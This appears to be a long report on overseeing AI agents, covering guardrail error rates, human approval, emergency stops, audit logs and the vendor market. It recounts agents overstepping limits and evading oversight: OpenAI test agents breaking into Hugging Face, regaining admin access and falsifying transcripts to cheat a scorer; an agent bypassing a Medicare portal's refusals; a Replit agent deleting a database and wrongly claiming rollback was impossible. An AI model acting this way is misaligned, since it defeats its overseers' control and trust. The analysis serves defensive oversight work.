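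Suppose a company's agents take one million actions, of which 100 are harmful, and a classifier has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 9,999 |
| No alert | 10 | 989,901 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alerts are correct, a precision of 0.9%. The classifier is fairly accurate, but harmless actions are so common that the 1% it wrongly flags far outnumber all the harmful ones. If 10,000 of the million actions were harmful, the same classifier would have a precision of about 48%. A vendor that publishes only recall and the false-positive rate therefore hasn't told customers what share of their alerts will be real.

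Choosing a threshold is also harder when harmful actions are rare. AWS recommends keeping the rule in log-only mode for days or weeks, then comparing precision and recall at different thresholds on labelled examples. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a week with 50,000 actions would contain about five harmful ones, too few to estimate recall, so the company would have to add its own test cases.

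If every alert blocks an action, the company loses 1% of its legitimate work. If a person instead spends five minutes on each alert, reviewing the alerts from the million actions takes about 840 hours. An automated second check can reduce this. Suppose it also has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. It would flag 81 harmful actions and about 100 harmless ones for review. Precision would be 45%, and review would take about 15 hours, but missed harmful actions would rise from 10 to 19.

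Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode that replaces most requests for user approval with automated decisions. Fixed rules allow read-only tools and edits to files inside the project, and a classifier judges most other actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier's quick first pass gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. A slower second pass reasons about the same input only if the first pass flags the action. The second pass cut the false-positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the share of missed dangerous actions from 6.6% to 17%. It therefore cleared about 95% of the false alarms, but also about 11% of the dangerous actions that the first pass had caught.

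Even at those rates, if one action in 10,000 were dangerous, only about 2% of blocked actions would be dangerous. False alarms matter less in Claude Code than elsewhere because a blocked agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to continue. Auto mode brings in a person only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. A false alarm that froze a supplier's payment for a day would do much more harm.

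Error rates also depend on the unit being counted. *ToolSafe* (2026) scores guardrails on single tool calls, whereas *DreamGuard* (2026) counts a whole harmless task as a false positive if any step triggers an intervention. If mistakes are independent, a 0.4% false-positive rate per call would produce at least one false alarm in about a third of harmless tasks with 100 checked calls (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33).

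### What tests of guardrails have found

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the first independent evaluation of auto mode. They gave Claude Code 128 requests to maintain software systems that made the goal clear but left the targets, the acceptable damage or the level of risk unclear. They compared auto mode's decision on each of 253 actions with the correct answer.

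*GuardianAgentBench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in six areas, including customer service and finance. All but one of its authors work at Vectara, which sells one of the three agent platforms tested, so the work is only partly independent. The paper's guardrails check each tool call an agent proposes for missing arguments, skipped steps and irrelevant tools, and send it feedback on what to correct.

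OpenAI publishes figures for Auto-review, a separate agent that decides whether OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, may act outside its sandbox. Anthropic's figures include results from a test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company that Anthropic engaged to attack auto mode.

| Test | Cases | Harmful or failed cases missed | Harmless cases blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues, independent | 253 actions in ambiguous tasks | 81% | 31.9% of those the classifier judged |
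| Naik and colleagues, mostly Vectara | 580 scenarios | 80.1% | 0.5% |
| Anthropic, own test | 52 real dangerous actions; 10,000 ordinary calls | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, with Apollo Research | Synthetic attacks | 7%, down from 12% before changes | Not given |
| OpenAI, own test | Synthetic overeager actions; real requests that users had approved | 9.7% | 0.9% |

The independent result is far worse than Anthropic's, but Ji and colleagues don't see a contradiction. They attribute the difference to their tasks, which were deliberately unclear about the agent's authority. Part of the 81% is due to edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of the actions and which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. Agents often edited a file to get the same effect when the usual command for a clean-up was unavailable. The classifier still missed 70.3% of the harmful actions among the 160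 that did reach it. The test dates from April, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more context.

Anthropic's 17% comes from only 52 cases. Even if they were a random sample, the 95% interval would run from about 9% to 30%.

The guardrails of Naik and colleagues recovered 19.9% of failures, mostly ordinary mistakes. The strongest models failed mainly by leaving out a necessary step, which a control that only looks for forbidden calls would not catch. Across the six models, the guardrails raised accuracy by 2.8 to 7.7 points more than safety instructions in the prompt did. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 both helped build the scenarios and judged the results. It disagreed with human annotators on 4 of 60 sampled cases, which makes a false-positive rate as small as 0.5% hard to rely on.

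The overeager actions in OpenAI's test include unintended data transfers and weakened security settings. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Vaughan, 2026) lists OpenAI's recall as 90.3% for these actions and 99.3% for prompt injection. OpenAI measured unnecessary refusals against requests that users had approved, so the 0.9% measures disagreement with users, who may have approved something dangerous. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer evaluates only actions that would cross a boundary and doesn't provide a deterministic guarantee.

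A guardrail can appear effective when the model would have resisted most attacks without it, as a comparison that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs shows. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% without auto mode, so the classifier had almost no successful attacks left to prevent. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time under full access and 5.83% under Auto-review, a reduction of about 70%. OpenAI has since released a newer version.

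Attackers who adapt to a guardrail generally get past it more often than tests with fixed cases suggest.

Costs are harder to compare. Anthropic reports that each tool call uses a small number of extra tokens (the units of text a model processes), and it no longer charges most subscribers for them. AWS charges by use. A company would also have to count the interrupted work and the hours staff spend on alerts.

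### Whether one AI system can supervise another

Gartner recommends guardian agents because it believes organisations can't trust AI agents to follow instructions. The same concern applies to guardian agents, but they can still be useful if they make different mistakes from the agents they supervise.

Suppose hidden text in suppliers' quotes misleads the purchasing agent into a harmful action in each of 100 tasks. A supervisor that misses 10% of harmful actions would let 10 through if its mistakes were unrelated to the agent's. If it reads the same quotes and the hidden text misleads it in 60% of those tasks, it would let 60 through. An ordinary test might still show that it catches 90% of harmful actions. Shared weaknesses are plausible when both models come from the same developer and were trained on similar data. Anthropic's classifier, for example, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 while supervising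 other Claude models.

Using a model from another supplier may reduce the overlap, but different suppliers also train on much of the same public text. Anthropic relies on giving the supervisor different information. Its classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. The agent therefore can't persuade it to approve an action, and hidden text in a quote never reaches it directly. When Anthropic added the explanations and results, the classifier did worse at catching overeager actions. With the restriction, however, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it.

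A narrower task should also help, since judging one action is easier than planning a whole project. But in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger and misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change without meaning that it could overwrite the project's history. Avoiding this kind of mistake requires understanding what people mean, which is the reason for using a model.

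When an agent delegates work to a sub-agent, its instructions look like a user's request to the classifier. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, while the user's original words are still available. It checks the sub-agent's actions again before the results return, in case something the sub-agent read has misled it.

Fixed rules underneath the supervisor limit the damage its mistakes can do. If the gateway refuses any order to an unapproved supplier, a misled guardian agent can't permit one. Anthropic's "hard denies" are weaker than this. They instruct the classifier never to approve certain categories of action, such as sending secrets outside the company, but the classifier still has to recognise that an action belongs to one of them.

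The supervising agent also needs oversight. A third model assigned to check it would itself need checking, so people and ordinary tests must provide the final check. Staff could regularly submit harmless copies of known bad actions and measure how many the supervisor catches, which would also show if it had stopped working. They could also review a random sample of the actions it allowed, because it raises no alert for the bad actions it misses.

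A guardian agent's authority matters as much as its accuracy. If it can only block actions that the written rules would allow, a wrong refusal causes a delay, and a missed one leaves the company with the protection it already had from the rules. If its approval replaces a person's, a wrong approval lets the action go ahead. Auto mode works in this second way, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

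### How well people approve

The strongest evidence on human approval comes from an Anthropic study comparing people with auto mode. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. During each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured.

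The testers rejected 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic's counts also show that the testers added little to auto mode. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed. Both missed 110. If every command had needed approval from both, 10.4% would still have passed, compared with 11% under auto mode alone.

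Anthropic has an interest in this result, and testers with nothing of their own at risk may take less care than engineers working on their company's systems. The comparison also omits how many harmless commands each side refused. Anthropic supports the result with data from real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But a model graded the harm, and because users chose their own mode, other differences between the sessions may explain part of the gap.

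In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. A careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all were harmless, but the figure is more worrying alongside the falling detection rate. Many users have also reduced how often they are asked. By June 2026, 62% had skipped permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands.

Experienced users seem to supervise agents differently from new users. New users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), The Greek Courier's reprint of Anthropic's research, reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new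 users. Interrupting lets a user redirect the agent, but it may come too late to stop an irreversible action.

An automated reviewer can reduce the number of approval requests that reach people. OpenAI says Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review. However, Vaughan (2026) warns in *When Guardian Approval Goes Wrong* that users may then approve the few remaining requests without checking them, assuming that the reviewer would have caught anything dangerous. He offers no data for this, but the remaining requests are the ones that most need careful human review.

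Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some users may reject a plan because they prefer a different one, but the gap suggests that people pay more attention to a plan for a whole task than to individual commands.

The EUR 5,000 threshold for the purchasing agent follows the same principle. If the agent places 2,000 orders a year and 100 exceed the threshold, a manager has about two to approve each week and can spend ten minutes on each. None of these studies tested purchasing managers, so their recall is unknown. The approval screen should show the manager the competing quotes from the purchasing system, because a misled agent may write a persuasive summary.

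## When an agent goes wrong: stopping, reconstructing and repairing

Written rules, classifiers and human approvers all let some harmful actions through, so an organisation also needs a plan for the ones they miss. The response has five steps:

1. Detect: an alert, an employee or an outsider reveals that the agent is doing harm.
2. Contain: staff prevent further harm.
3. Reconstruct: investigators establish what the agent did, for whom and under which rules.
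4. Repair: staff undo the damage or make up for it.
5. Learn: the organisation changes its controls.

The steps overlap in practice. Staff usually have to contain an incident before they understand it, and investigators often find something still running, which then has to be contained too.

Agents work fast, so delay is expensive. An agent that takes 20 actions a minute has taken 300 by the time someone notices it after 15 minutes. More generally, the number of actions is

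*N* = *r* × (*d* + *s*)

where *r* is the number of actions per minute, *d* is the number of minutes until someone notices and *s* is the number of minutes from then until the agent stops. If staff spend another half hour deciding what to do, the total rises from 300 to 900. A limit of two actions a minute would have kept it to 90 without anyone noticing sooner.

### Four ways to stop an agent

Imagine that the purchasing agent has started making false promises to suppliers. It has already given two sub-agents the job of chasing late quotes, scheduled a program to read replies every morning and sent dozens of emails. Staff can intervene in four places, and each leaves something running:

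| Action | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the process | The agent's own cycle of model calls and tool calls | Sub-agents in separate processes, the scheduled program and any credentials that still work |
| Revoke credentials | New sign-ins, and calls to systems that check for revocation | The process itself, its other credentials and tokens that some systems accept until they expire |
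| Block tools at the gateway | Calls that pass through the gateway | Commands on the agent's own machine and calls by other routes |
| Isolate the environment | Traffic between the agent's machines and everything else | Work inside the environment and programs hosted elsewhere |

None of these recalls an email. An order that the purchasing system has accepted also stands until someone cancels it there.

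Blocking one tool is the least disruptive option, since the agent can keep searching catalogues while staff read its emails. Isolation is more disruptive, but it keeps the process alive for investigators, whereas stopping the process may erase anything the harness hasn't saved. Revoking access may not stop the agent immediately. If a token lasts an hour and the purchasing system never checks whether it has been revoked, a sub-agent making 20 calls a minute could make another 1,200 calls.

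Microsoft's threat model for the Agent Governance Toolkit lists a kill switch, a way to withdraw the trust that other agents place in an agent, and circuit breakers, which cut off activity automatically when failures mount. The toolkit doesn't track the keys and tokens an agent holds, so a company that uses the kill switch has to revoke them separately. Netzilo, a security supplier, claims its product can isolate or terminate a compromised agent in real time, but the announcement in Help Net Security, *Netzilo adds runtime governance for AI agents across major platforms*, gives no measured times.

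A partial stop can leave agents with a way to regain access, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026. Its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test of their hacking ability. Days earlier, staff had discovered that agents had taken control of an internal software service. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff took the service offline on 5 July, revoked the agents' credentials and resumed the tests on 7 July with new restrictions. Agents reached the public internet on 8 July. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found secrets left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access.

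The later clean-up was much broader. In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six computing workloads that agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used to exchange messages. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down everything running on the family of models involved, but they later found another version and shut it down on 29 July. An organisation can only stop what it knows is running, so an emergency stop depends on the inventory of agents.

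### Undoing what the agent did

Perhaps 240 of the purchasing agent's 300 actions were catalogue searches, 15 were draft orders and 45 were emails. Staff can ignore most of the searches and delete the drafts in a few minutes. The emails take longer because someone has to read each one and decide whether the supplier needs a correction.

The table also includes actions that the agent could take only if the company gave it more tools:

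| Action | Can the company reverse it? | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Draft an order | Yes | Delete the draft |
| Submit an order | Often, until the supplier ships the goods | Cancel it and pay any fee |
| Delete a contract from the database | Yes, if a recent backup exists | Restore the backup |
| Pay an invoice | Only if the recipient or the bank cooperates | Ask for a refund |
| Email a false promise | No | Send a correction |
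| Reveal one supplier's price to another | No | Inform the affected supplier and perhaps reopen the bidding |

A compensating step is a new action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it, such as a refund or a correction. Microsoft's toolkit supports sagas, which are sequences of steps that each have a compensating step prepared in advance. If steps *T*₁ to *Tₖ* succeed and the next one fails, the software runs the compensating steps in reverse order, from *Cₖ* back to *C*₁. An order for monitors might look like this:

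1. Reserve EUR 4,800 of the budget (compensating step: release the money).
2. Create the order (cancel it).
3. Email the supplier to confirm (email a cancellation).
4. Book a delivery slot.

If the booking fails, the software emails the cancellation, cancels the order and then releases the money. Releasing the money first would let another agent spend it while the order still stood.

Sagas suit failures better than misbehaviour. A failed booking triggers the compensating steps automatically, but an email containing a false promise still sends successfully, so a person or a separate check has to start the repair. The compensating steps also need working credentials. If staff have revoked the agent's access to email, the cancellation has to go out from another account. Automatically cancelling all of an agent's recent orders could also cancel some that employees need.

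A company can make some irreversible actions reversible by delaying them. If the harness had held outgoing emails for 20 minutes, all 45 would still have been in the queue when staff noticed the problem after 15 minutes, and staff would have had at least five minutes to stop them. However, the delay would also make every legitimate email arrive 20 minutes late.

Staff shouldn't rely on the agent to tell them what they can recover. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, reported that a Replit coding agent had deleted his live database during a freeze on changes. The agent claimed that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of development and live databases. Judging from the two men's public statements, this separation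 would probably have prevented the deletion, since the agent could have damaged only the development copy.

### What a log needs for reconstruction

Investigators can only repair the right things if the records connect each action to its cause and its effect. For the forty monitors, a useful log entry would contain at least six facts besides the time:

| Fact | Example | What investigators learn from it |
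|---|---|---|
| Identity | The purchasing agent, with the number of this particular copy | Which agent to stop |
| Delegated authority | The employee who asked, and the limits on what the agent could do for her | Whether the agent exceeded its authority |
| Inputs | Her request, the three quotes and the arguments of the call | What may have misled the agent |
| Rule version | Version 14 of the spending rules | Which limits applied at the time |
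| Decision | Allowed without human approval | Whether the control worked as written |
| Result | The order number from the purchasing system | What needs repair |

A field missing from the log can make an incident impossible to explain. If the company lowered its approval threshold from EUR 10,000 to EUR 5,000 on Tuesday, an unapproved order for EUR 7,000 looks like a breach unless the log records that Monday's rules applied. The log also needs to store copies of inputs, since a link to a supplier's web page won't show what the agent read once the supplier edits the page. These copies make the log sensitive, because they include confidential prices and perhaps passwords.

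The result of an agent's action is the easiest fact to get wrong when reconstructing an incident. Microsoft acknowledges that its toolkit's audit log records what an agent attempted and whether the rules allowed it, but doesn't verify that the action succeeded. In Microsoft's example, a web service responds to an agent's data request with a success code but stale data. The log records the action as allowed and executed, although the agent didn't get what it needed.

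An order can go wrong in a similar way if the connection fails after the purchasing system creates the order but before it returns the order number. The harness receives only an error, so the agent may try again and order another forty monitors. A log of attempts shows two permitted calls, whether they created no orders, one or two. Investigators have to check the purchasing system to find out how many orders exist, and a repair program that assumes every permitted call succeeded might try to cancel orders that don't exist.

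Microsoft says it is building checks that run after an action and record its outcome as succeeded, failed or unknown. Staff could then look up the actions marked "unknown". Until those checks are available, Microsoft recommends that customers validate results in their own application code. A company can also compare the agent's log with the purchasing system's records every day. A log entry with no matching order suggests a failed call, and an order missing from the log suggests that an agent bypassed it.

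Agents may also interfere with records they can reach. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, examined the agents in the Hugging Face incident. The agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, and some worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one that ran. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it small in scale. Companies should therefore have the gateway or the tool write the main log where the agent can't change it. Tamper-evident logs can reveal later edits, but they don't help if the original entry was false.

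### How Hugging Face and OpenAI traced the attack

OpenAI had signs of trouble before its agents reached Hugging Face, but Hugging Face was the first to detect the attack itself. The main events, all in 2026, were:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads OpenAI's staff to the test, but the on-call team advises that they don't need to stop it |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service |
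| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to begin stopping the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

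Hugging Face had caught and contained the attack without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to Dubach's summary of the company's findings. This means OpenAI took another week to work out that its own agents were responsible.

In June, monitoring produced an alert and staff traced it to the right test, but the failure came in the decision that followed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's report that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI writes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and that the leaders responsible for detection and response didn't know on 5 and 6 July how significant the agents' communication with each other was.

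The two companies identified the agents by comparing records. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. The companies needed both OpenAI's records of what its agents had collected and Hugging Face's records of what an intruder had used to establish that they were investigating the same incident.

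Hugging Face's logs were detailed enough for an AI model to rebuild a timeline of about 17,600 events, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, published by DeepLearning.AI. Commercial providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out, so Hugging Face ran an openly available model on its own hardware. This also kept the logs, which contained stolen credentials, inside the company. An organisation that plans to investigate incidents with AI should check beforehand that the model will accept the task.

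METR had access to more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. It established from these that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated with each other, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. An ordinary log of tool calls could have shown what those agents did, but the transcripts also helped explain their motive, which was mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

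METR's reconstruction has limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their data missed a small part of the activity. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that, with exceptions it notes, nothing removed was important to its conclusions. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's response or planned fixes, so the dates of the alerts and stops come largely from OpenAI's own account.

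Finding the root cause takes longer still. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to establish which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address it. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

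### The Medicare portal and the slow route to disclosure

In the other case, nobody noticed for almost two months. An OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. Its dates follow Australian Eastern Standard Time:

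- On 19 June, the agent entered the portal and retrieved public and non-public data.
- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident.
- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tips from the public.
- On 11 September, the agency's staff saw the email during a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
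- On 15 September, they confirmed the weakness that OpenAI had described.

The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator nine days after OpenAI's email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), he criticised OpenAI's delay and said investigators would also examine why the government's own systems hadn't detected the access.

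OpenAI took about 54 days to find the incident and another 29 to report it. Australian officials confirmed the weakness only five days after the email arrived, even though it first went to a general inbox. Better detection would have saved the most time, but a company can more easily shorten the reporting delay because it already knows what happened.

Old records made the late discovery possible. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began reviewing billions of past test and training runs and found the incident among them. If it had deleted records after 30 days, the records of the June runs would have been gone before the July attack prompted the review. But records can't help contain an incident if nobody examines them until months later.

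The available accounts agree that the damage was limited. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and that the information the agent obtained included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. This finding depends on OpenAI's own review. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, while Albanese called the situation unacceptable. Bot Mutiny, a website that tracks such incidents, reports in *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) that the government has published the recommendations of its rapid review but not the findings. Outsiders therefore can't easily check how the agencies responded.

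OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors models in real time during tests and receives an alert if they use the internet in an unexpected way. He said this had allowed OpenAI to notify the state of New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). That would be a large improvement on 83 days, but it is a single case and the 48-hour figure comes from OpenAI. The Australian government plans to make such reports mandatory.

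### Which available controls might have helped

Both incidents involved a laboratory's own agents. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards in the Hugging Face case to measure what its models could do, and the agent in the Medicare case also lacked the usual safeguards. Neither incident directly tests the platforms that companies buy to govern agents in ordinary work, so the following judgements about which controls would have acted are inferences.

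In the Medicare case, a limit on refusals is the most promising control. The portal had refused the agent some of the data before the agent found another way in. Claude Code's auto mode already brings in a person after three refusals in a row, and a similar rule could have paused this agent. For that to work, the harness would have had to count the portal's responses as refusals, even though they came from an outside website rather than the company's own policy engine. A list of permitted websites would probably not have helped, because a researcher studying Australian health spending would have put the statistics portal on it.

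In the Hugging Face case, network restrictions alone seem less likely to have helped, because OpenAI already had them and its agents got around them through an internal service they were allowed to use. Separate credentials for each agent would have made it easier to see which agents were misusing that service and to cut them off. OpenAI had given many of its workloads the same credential and removed it only after the July outage.

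Reviewing the agents' actions and reasoning as they ran might also have caught the attack. OpenAI later tested Auto-review, its automated reviewer, on some of the agents' transcripts and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. OpenAI also claims that the monitoring it now runs on models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Both results are OpenAI's own, and its staff already knew about the incident when they improved their detection methods. An alert would also have helped only if staff had responded better than they did in June, when they investigated and let the test continue.

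### Whether emergency stops work in time

OpenAI's published timeline records one real emergency stop. On 19 July, responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert at 12:03. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets and created a new administrator account. An agent taking 20 actions a minute would take 6,680 in that time.

The company has since set a target for its monitoring to notify staff within 30 minutes of surfacing worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. Meeting both targets would cut the delay to about an hour, or 1,200 actions at the same rate. OpenAI is also developing a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert, and tools for stopping all tests of a given type across the company. Its report doesn't give results from drills.

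A company could run its own drill with the purchasing agent. Staff would start a copy connected to a test version of the purchasing system and let it create sub-agents and a scheduled program. Someone who didn't know when the drill would happen would then respond to an alert. Staff would record the time from the alert to the last tool call and test whether any of the agent's old credentials still worked. The next morning, they would check whether the scheduled program had run.

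A few successful drills don't prove much about reliability. If the stop works in all of ten independent drills, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 26% (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05, the same calculation as for the purchasing agent's test orders). Drills are more useful for finding specific faults, such as an unlisted sub-agent or an alert sent to an employee who had left.

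## Who supplies the controls and whether the supplier should be independent

An organisation that wants to block or stop its purchasing agent can use a control from the company that supplies the agent's platform (a platform-native control), buy one from a different company (an independent layer) or install an open-source tool. The choice affects which agents the control can reach, what information it has and whose interests may influence its design.

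### Where the suppliers started

Most suppliers extended a product they already sold, and that older product usually still determines which stage they cover best:

| Starting point | Examples | Stage covered best |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and agent platforms | Microsoft Agent 365, AWS AgentCore Policy | Registration and runtime control on the supplier's own platform |
| Security companies | Palo Alto Networks, Check Point | Detecting and containing attacks |
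| Identity companies | Okta, PlainID | Credentials and permissions |
| Compliance software | Trustible, Credo AI | Risk assessment and approval before deployment |
| New specialists | Arcjet, Airia | Runtime checks across several platforms |
| Open-source projects | Agent Governance Toolkit, asago | Rules inside the agent's program (the toolkit); turning written policy into tests and settings (asago) |

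A product that is strong at one stage may do little at another. Trustible (2026) sells software that lists a company's AI systems, grades their risks and tracks approvals. Its chief technology officer, Andrew Gamino-Cheong, says the governance challenge "isn't about monitoring models in production". A company could use Trustible to record who approved the purchasing agent, but it would need another product to block one of the agent's orders.

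Identity companies have the opposite gap. PlainID (2026) claims to check an agent's permissions at every step, from the prompt to the tool call and the final answer. But in March it was still preparing its functions for finding and registering agents.

Security companies have long experience of detecting intruders, but intruders may not be the main problem. PlainID quotes a Gartner forecast that, through 2028, at least 80% of unauthorised agent transactions will result from internal violations, such as oversharing information, rather than malicious attacks. If that is right, a product that looks only for attackers will miss most unauthorised transactions. The forecast favours companies that sell permission controls, as PlainID does.

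Platform suppliers are trying to cover every stage. In October, Microsoft announced its own guardian agents, which investigate changes in risk and recommend or apply containment, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* (2026). The guardian agents share a registry with Agent 365, so security and IT staff work from the same list of agents.

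The open-source project asago starts from a company's written policies. ITPro's *Red Hat launches new open source project to drive AI governance* says the software interprets these documents, matches their requirements to known risks, generates safety tests, recommends guardrails, and then produces settings that engineers can deploy. Red Hat says each step can be traced from a clause in the policy to a specific test or runtime control.

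### Four names for overlapping markets

During 2026, two research firms, Gartner and Forrester, gave this market four names:

| Name | Firm and date | What the products are meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian agents | Gartner, February | Supervise agents and intervene while they work |
| Agentic control planes | Forrester, second quarter | Apply the same controls to agents from many suppliers |
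| AI governance platforms | Gartner, June | Keep a company's use of AI within laws, policies and risk rules |
| AI agent management platforms | Gartner, October | Manage the security, governance and cost of agents wherever they run |

Gartner's guide required a guardian agent to combine visibility, continuous evaluation and runtime enforcement, so a product that only monitors agents would not qualify, according to AI Era's third-party summary, *Gartner Market Guide for Guardian Agents (Feb 2026)*. Yet the summary lists nearly 50 suppliers in six segments, including Okta, which manages sign-ins, and Bynder, which manages companies' marketing content. Buyers therefore can't assume that a listed product can stop a tool call.

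Forrester had earlier divided the software around agents into three "planes" for building agents, fitting them into business processes and overseeing them. Its *Announcing Our Evaluation Of The Agent Control Plane Market* described existing oversight products as early, uneven and mostly tied to one supplier's ecosystem. Forrester's later landscape report covered 33 suppliers, according to Airia (2026), which is one of them. The suppliers include cloud companies, monitoring companies, suppliers of software interfaces and makers of agent frameworks (WSO2).

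Gartner's June and October reports were Magic Quadrants, charts that place suppliers by their ability to execute and the completeness of their vision. IBM appears in both. The June report covered watsonx.governance, its risk and compliance software. For October, *IBM named a Leader in the 2026 Gartner® Magic Quadrant™* (Livingston and Ashoori, 2026) presents that software together with watsonx Orchestrate, which coordinates agents and applies runtime controls. The October chart also shows Microsoft, AWS, Salesforce and ServiceNow, along with smaller companies such as Gravitee and Lyzr. Microsoft's entry was Agent 365 (Abdo and Smith, 2026, *Microsoft named a Leader in the 2026 Gartner® Magic Quadrant™*).

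One company can also be listed under several labels. Airia appears in Gartner's guardian agent guide, in Forrester's landscape of control planes and in a separate Forrester landscape of 30 "responsible AI" suppliers (BriefGlance's *Airia Recognized in Forrester’s Responsible AI Solutions Landscape*). Fiddler, a monitoring company that promotes its own "AI control plane", acknowledges that many companies have applied the term to products they already sold.

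Buyers can compare products more easily if they group them by the job they need done. Frontier separates four jobs that vendors all call AI governance: running a company's AI programme, checking how particular systems behave, authorising decisions in live use, and detecting or responding to attacks. A rule against unapproved suppliers belongs to the third job, however the product is labelled.

Much of this research reaches the public through the companies it covers. AgilePoint, for example, offers free copies of Gartner's guardian agent guide, which lists AgilePoint as a supplier. Suppliers have an incentive to publicise favourable passages. Their press releases carry a disclaimer that Gartner's publications are opinions and not statements of fact.

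### Estimates of the market's size

Gartner has published several estimates for AI governance software, and they don't agree:

| Release | Spending in 2026 | Later forecast |
|---|---|---|
| February, "AI governance" | $492 million | More than $1 billion by 2030 |
| June, "AI governance platforms", quoted by Trustible | About $182 million, if growth is steady | More than $1.4 billion by 2030 |
| August, "AI governance platforms" | $275 million | $462 million in 2027 |

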